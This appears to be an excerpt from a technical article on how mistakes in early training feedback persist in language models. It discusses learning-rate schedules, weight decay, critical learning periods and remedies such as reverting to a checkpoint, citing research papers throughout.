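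A real model has a different curvature in each direction in which its parameters can move. Patterns that affect nearly every answer, such as tone or length, probably have a high curvature, and rare subjects a low one. The table follows a mistake through 1,000 steps of bad feedback and then 1,000 steps of good feedback. The first percentage is how far the model has moved towards the mistake by the end of the bad feedback:

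| ηλ | Half-life in steps | After the bad feedback | After the good feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 100% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 693 | 63% | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.00001 | 69,314 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first phase of training changes the model very little along directions with low curvature, and the second phase undoes very little of that change. The remaining damage is greatest in directions where the half-life is close to the length of each phase. In this model, no more than a quarter of the mistake can remain if the two phases have the same length, learning rate and curvature.

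That limit holds only if the good feedback covers the same subject as the mistake. If it doesn't, the loss on the good feedback has no curvature in the direction of the mistake, so training on it leaves the mistake in place. For example, a thousand new comparisons about writing style may do nothing to correct an early mistake about medicine. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) includes this effect in its quadratic model, where each of two datasets has some features that the other lacks.

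AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. As Bergsma, Dey and Hestness explain in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, the final parameters are then a weighted average of all the updates, with less weight on the early ones. In one of their settings for a 610-million-parameter model, the averaging period was about a tenth of the run, so at the peak learning rate an update's direct contribution would halve in about 7% of the run.

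Weight decay shrinks early updates far less in fine-tuning, where learning rates are often much lower. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1, 1,000 steps would shrink an early update by only 0.01%.

Bergsma and colleagues found that finished models perform about as well on their earliest training batches as on text they have never seen. This shows that the models have forgotten the individual examples, but those examples may still have had a lasting effect. Later batches came from the same source, and the models learned the same general patterns from them. An early batch with a systematic error could leave a bias in a model even after the model has forgotten every example in it.

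### Early training that leaves a lasting mark

In the quadratic model, enough good data removes an early mistake in any direction that the data covers. Experiments on image networks suggest that deeper networks don't always recover fully.

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared networks with animals that have impaired senses early in life. Researchers gave the networks degraded input for the first part of training and normal input afterwards. If the switch came too late, final performance stayed lower no matter how long training continued. The networks were most sensitive to degraded input during the early phase when accuracy normally rises fastest.

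*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image network, and found the same pattern after 160 passes through clean data. It also reports a result closer to the problem of early feedback. Networks first trained on only 1,000 examples ended up less accurate, even after 160 further passes through the full dataset, and they lost more accuracy than with degraded input. Training too long on too few examples at the start was enough to do harm, even when the examples were not wrong.

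This can happen even in simple networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply and add, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. When a network has two pathways, such as one for each eye, they compete during learning, and an early fault in one affects how the network learns every feature. The quadratic model has no such competition, which may be why it recovers fully.

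Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a related problem called primacy bias, an agent's tendency to rely too heavily on its first experiences. Those experiences shape the agent's behaviour, which determines what it experiences next. One remedy is to periodically reset some of the network's layers to random values while keeping the stored experience. The agent then relearns from all its data without the old weights in those layers.

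It is unclear how much of this applies to feedback for language models. The image networks started from random parameters, whereas a language model has finished the fastest phase of its learning before it receives any feedback. A few thousand poor labels are also a small part of what it has learned from. But reinforcement learning on a language model does have the loop that causes primacy bias, because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. If early rewards make it stop attempting a good method, even accurate later rewards can't reinforce that method.

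### Good feedback that arrives too late

Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which discounts whatever comes last. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth of the run accounts for 19% of the sum of all the learning rates, and the last tenth for only 1%. Suppose a developer presents feedback in order of date and gives the first tenth a weight of 0.1. Those old labels still contribute 1.9% of the original sum, nearly twice as much as the newest ones. Later training reduces some of the early influence, but the weights don't have the effect the developer intended. Shuffling the labels before training avoids the problem.

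The best evidence about order comes from pretraining, where developers often save their best text for the end. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text sorted from worst to best. With a constant learning rate, this order worked much better than a random one, but the advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed as usual. Using a milder decay and averaging the last few saved versions of the model raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order. Like a low final learning rate, averaging reduces noise in the parameters, but it doesn't require the last training steps to be tiny.

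*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports more than 250 runs in which models that had already trained on web text continued with a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, it was better to introduce the mathematics earlier and mix it with web text. When the rate was constant, it was better to save all the mathematics for the end. The sum of the learning rates suggests why. If mathematics makes up a tenth of the text and the rate falls to zero, its share of that sum is:

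| Placement of the mathematical text | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only text in the last tenth of the phase | 10% | 1% |
| Half of the text in the last fifth | 10% | 2% |
| A tenth of the text throughout | 10% | 10% |

At a constant learning rate, a lesson's placement doesn't change its share, so the best placement is the latest one, which leaves the least time for other text to weaken the lesson. If the learning rate falls during training, later placements lose most of their share.

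In all 19 sets of tests, the best schedule kept the learning rate high when the mathematics arrived and lowered it only near the end. The decay took up the final 10% to 40% of the training left after the mathematics first appeared. If all the mathematics comes in the last tenth of training and the rate falls only during the final 40% of that period, the mathematics' share is still about 8%. The tests measured how well the models predicted mathematical text, so they don't show that the same percentages suit preference training.

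A single sudden drop in the learning rate can have a similar effect. Bergsma and colleagues cut the rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of a run. High-quality data helped most when placed before the cut, although the training loss fell fastest after it. They use the same reasoning to explain a result from Llama 3. Training on maths problems at the end of the run improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a school maths test, but not the 405-billion-parameter model's. For the larger model, that final stage lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero.

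The rapid fall in loss that comes with a lower learning rate can be misleading, because it reveals progress the model had already made. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training to a journey down a river valley. At a high rate, the model bounces between the valley's sides while still moving downstream. Lowering the rate lets it settle to the bottom, and the loss falls.

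A developer who adds good data while lowering the learning rate may overestimate how much the data helped. Bergsma and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.5% when its developers continued training on the same mixture of data and lowered the rate to zero. Any test of late feedback needs a comparison run with the same learning-rate schedule and ordinary data.

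The final phase also has to be long enough for a fair comparison. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model with weight decay ended up worse than one without it when the learning rate fell over the last 10% of training, but better when the learning rate fell over the last 30%. The ranking of two ways of discounting feedback could reverse in the same way.

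If the learning rate has already reached zero, the developer can raise it again before adding better data. *Zamba* (2024) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, returning to the maximum rate and then lowering it quickly worked better than continuing from the low final rate. The new phase mixed 40% new data with 60% of the original data, which may have limited forgetting.

The position of data within such a phase still matters. Bergsma and colleagues trained a finished 3.9-billion-parameter model on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion from a blend rich in mathematics. At all three peak learning rates they tried, placing that blend about halfway through gave better results than placing it at the end. The differences were small, and at the highest rate the model ended up worse than before the extra training, even with the better placement. A higher learning rate gives late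 feedback more influence, but it can also make the model lose more of what it learned earlier.

### Removing an early influence

The most complete remedy is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the bad feedback. This removes all of the feedback's effects on the parameters, including those no one has noticed. The developer then has to repeat all the later training, and loses anything correct the model learned from the early feedback unless that feedback stays in the data at a lower weight. The developer also has to check the other models used in training, because if a reward model learned the same mistake, training with it will reintroduce the mistake into the restored policy.

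An older checkpoint may also be easier to train. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that models with more pretraining lost more of their performance on other tasks after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining. They suggest that lowering the learning rate moves a model into a sharper minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. So a checkpoint from before the rate fell could be a better starting point than the finished model. But going back too far loses general ability, and neither result concerns removing bad feedback.

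A partial reset takes less compute but is less precise. Resetting a language model's last layers to random values would destroy useful knowledge from pretraining, so it makes more sense to return them to their pretrained values. Any mistake stored in the other layers would remain. Moving all the parameters halfway back to their earlier values weakens useful and harmful changes alike. Both kinds of reset need further training because the layers may no longer work well together.

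A lower learning rate during the early phase works only if the developer suspects in advance that the first feedback will be poor. In the example with ηλ = 0.001, cutting the early rate to a tenth reduces the mistake that remains at the end from 23% to 3.5%. It also reduces what the model learns from correct early feedback, so that by the end of the early phase it has moved only 9.5% of the way to the right answer instead of 63%. That loss is acceptable if better feedback on the same subjects is coming, but not if some subjects appear only in the early feedback.

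These remedies differ most in what the developer must do beforehand. Lowering the early rate requires guessing the quality of the feedback correctly, while returning to an earlier checkpoint requires having saved it, along with the original labels and their dates. Storage is cheap compared with training, so saving a checkpoint before each new round of feedback is the safer choice. It also lets the developer compare models trained with and without the doubtful feedback.
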